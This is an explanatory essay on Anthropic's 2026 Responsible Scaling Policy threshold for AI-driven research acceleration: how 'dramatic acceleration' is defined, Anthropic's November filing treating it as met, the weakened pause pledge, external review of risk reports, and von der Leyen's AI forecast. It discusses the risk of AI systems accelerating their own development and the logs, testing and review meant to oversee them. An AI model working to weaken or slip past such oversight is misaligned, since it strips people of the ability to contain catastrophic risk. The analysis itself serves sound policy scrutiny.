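Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, includes a threshold of this kind for AI that automates research. The company can act on it before observing the danger. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

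Dramatic acceleration has two main conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. Second, much of the doubling must plausibly come from AI doing research, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

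Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Progress compounds, so if an ordinary year improves a model's effective computing power ninefold, a year at double the rate improves it 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that the old wording was ambiguous. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

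The threshold therefore requires a large acceleration but not much proof of it. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8 times, so observation alone doesn't show whether the rate had doubled. The test is harder to meet because it uses the fastest earlier period as the baseline. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year on average but by 12 in its best period, it would now have to rise by 24. The policy doesn't specify how probable an expected doubling has to be or how soon it has to happen.

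Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. On November 2, it told investors that it might be getting close. METR published its findings three days later, and METR's Ajeya Cotra said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On November 10, Anthropic amended its filing to treat the threshold as met, based on what it expected from future models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* emphasises that this was a reassessment of future risk, not an announcement that AI could already improve itself unaided.

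Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for Anthropic's stock market listing. Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks, because investors may sue if they lose money on one they weren't told about. This makes a deliberate falsehood less likely, but it also encourages companies to warn about things that may never happen. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility of a doubling seriously, but weaker evidence that a doubling will happen.

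Anthropic's policy is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic, which can change it with its board's approval. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even hackers backed by powerful states couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

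The original 2023 policy was tougher. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it now promises to delay only in limited cases. One such case is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay as needed until it could argue strongly that the catastrophic risk was contained. This case may never arise, because OpenAI is so close behind.

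It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the response is less burdensome. A company that has to stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong motive to conclude that it hasn't, and a lighter obligation makes it easier to be honest. But a lighter obligation also does less to reduce the danger.

The most useful consequence may be better evidence. If Anthropic redacts so much of a risk report on a model past the threshold that readers can't judge the report's conclusions, it must show at least one outside reviewer the full report, except for anything it legally has to withhold. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish criticism, including of the redactions. But this rule applies to particular models, and Anthropic based its November statement on models it expects to build, so it isn't clear that any existing model triggers the review.

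### Von der Leyen's forecast

In a May 2025 speech about the European Union's budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. When they negotiated the current budget, she said, they had thought this would happen only around 2050. Dozens of scientists later signed an open letter asking her to retract the claim. When asked for its evidence, the Commission cited public statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which the scientists dismissed as marketing driven by profit and ideology.

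The scientists were applying the standard for belief. When the head of the Commission says "we expect", people assume her staff have weighed the evidence, but the Commission had relied on three executives whose companies gain from such forecasts. The largest survey of AI researchers at the time put the chance that machines could do every task by 2047 at 50%. That is a harder milestone than approaching human reasoning, but the survey was no reason to treat 2050 as an obsolete guess.

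Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget that could respond quickly to new technology. For that, she needed only a reasonable chance that AI would advance quickly during the next budget period. She could have said that company leaders expected human-level reasoning within a year or two, that most researchers expected it much later, and that the budget should work in either case. Her argument would have been just as good, and the scientists would have had little to ask her to retract.

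Her deadline is the end of this month. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics this year but still makes mistakes about pictures of coffee mugs, so both sides can claim that events support them. Even if she was right, the scientists had good reason to object, because a correct forecast can rest on poor evidence.
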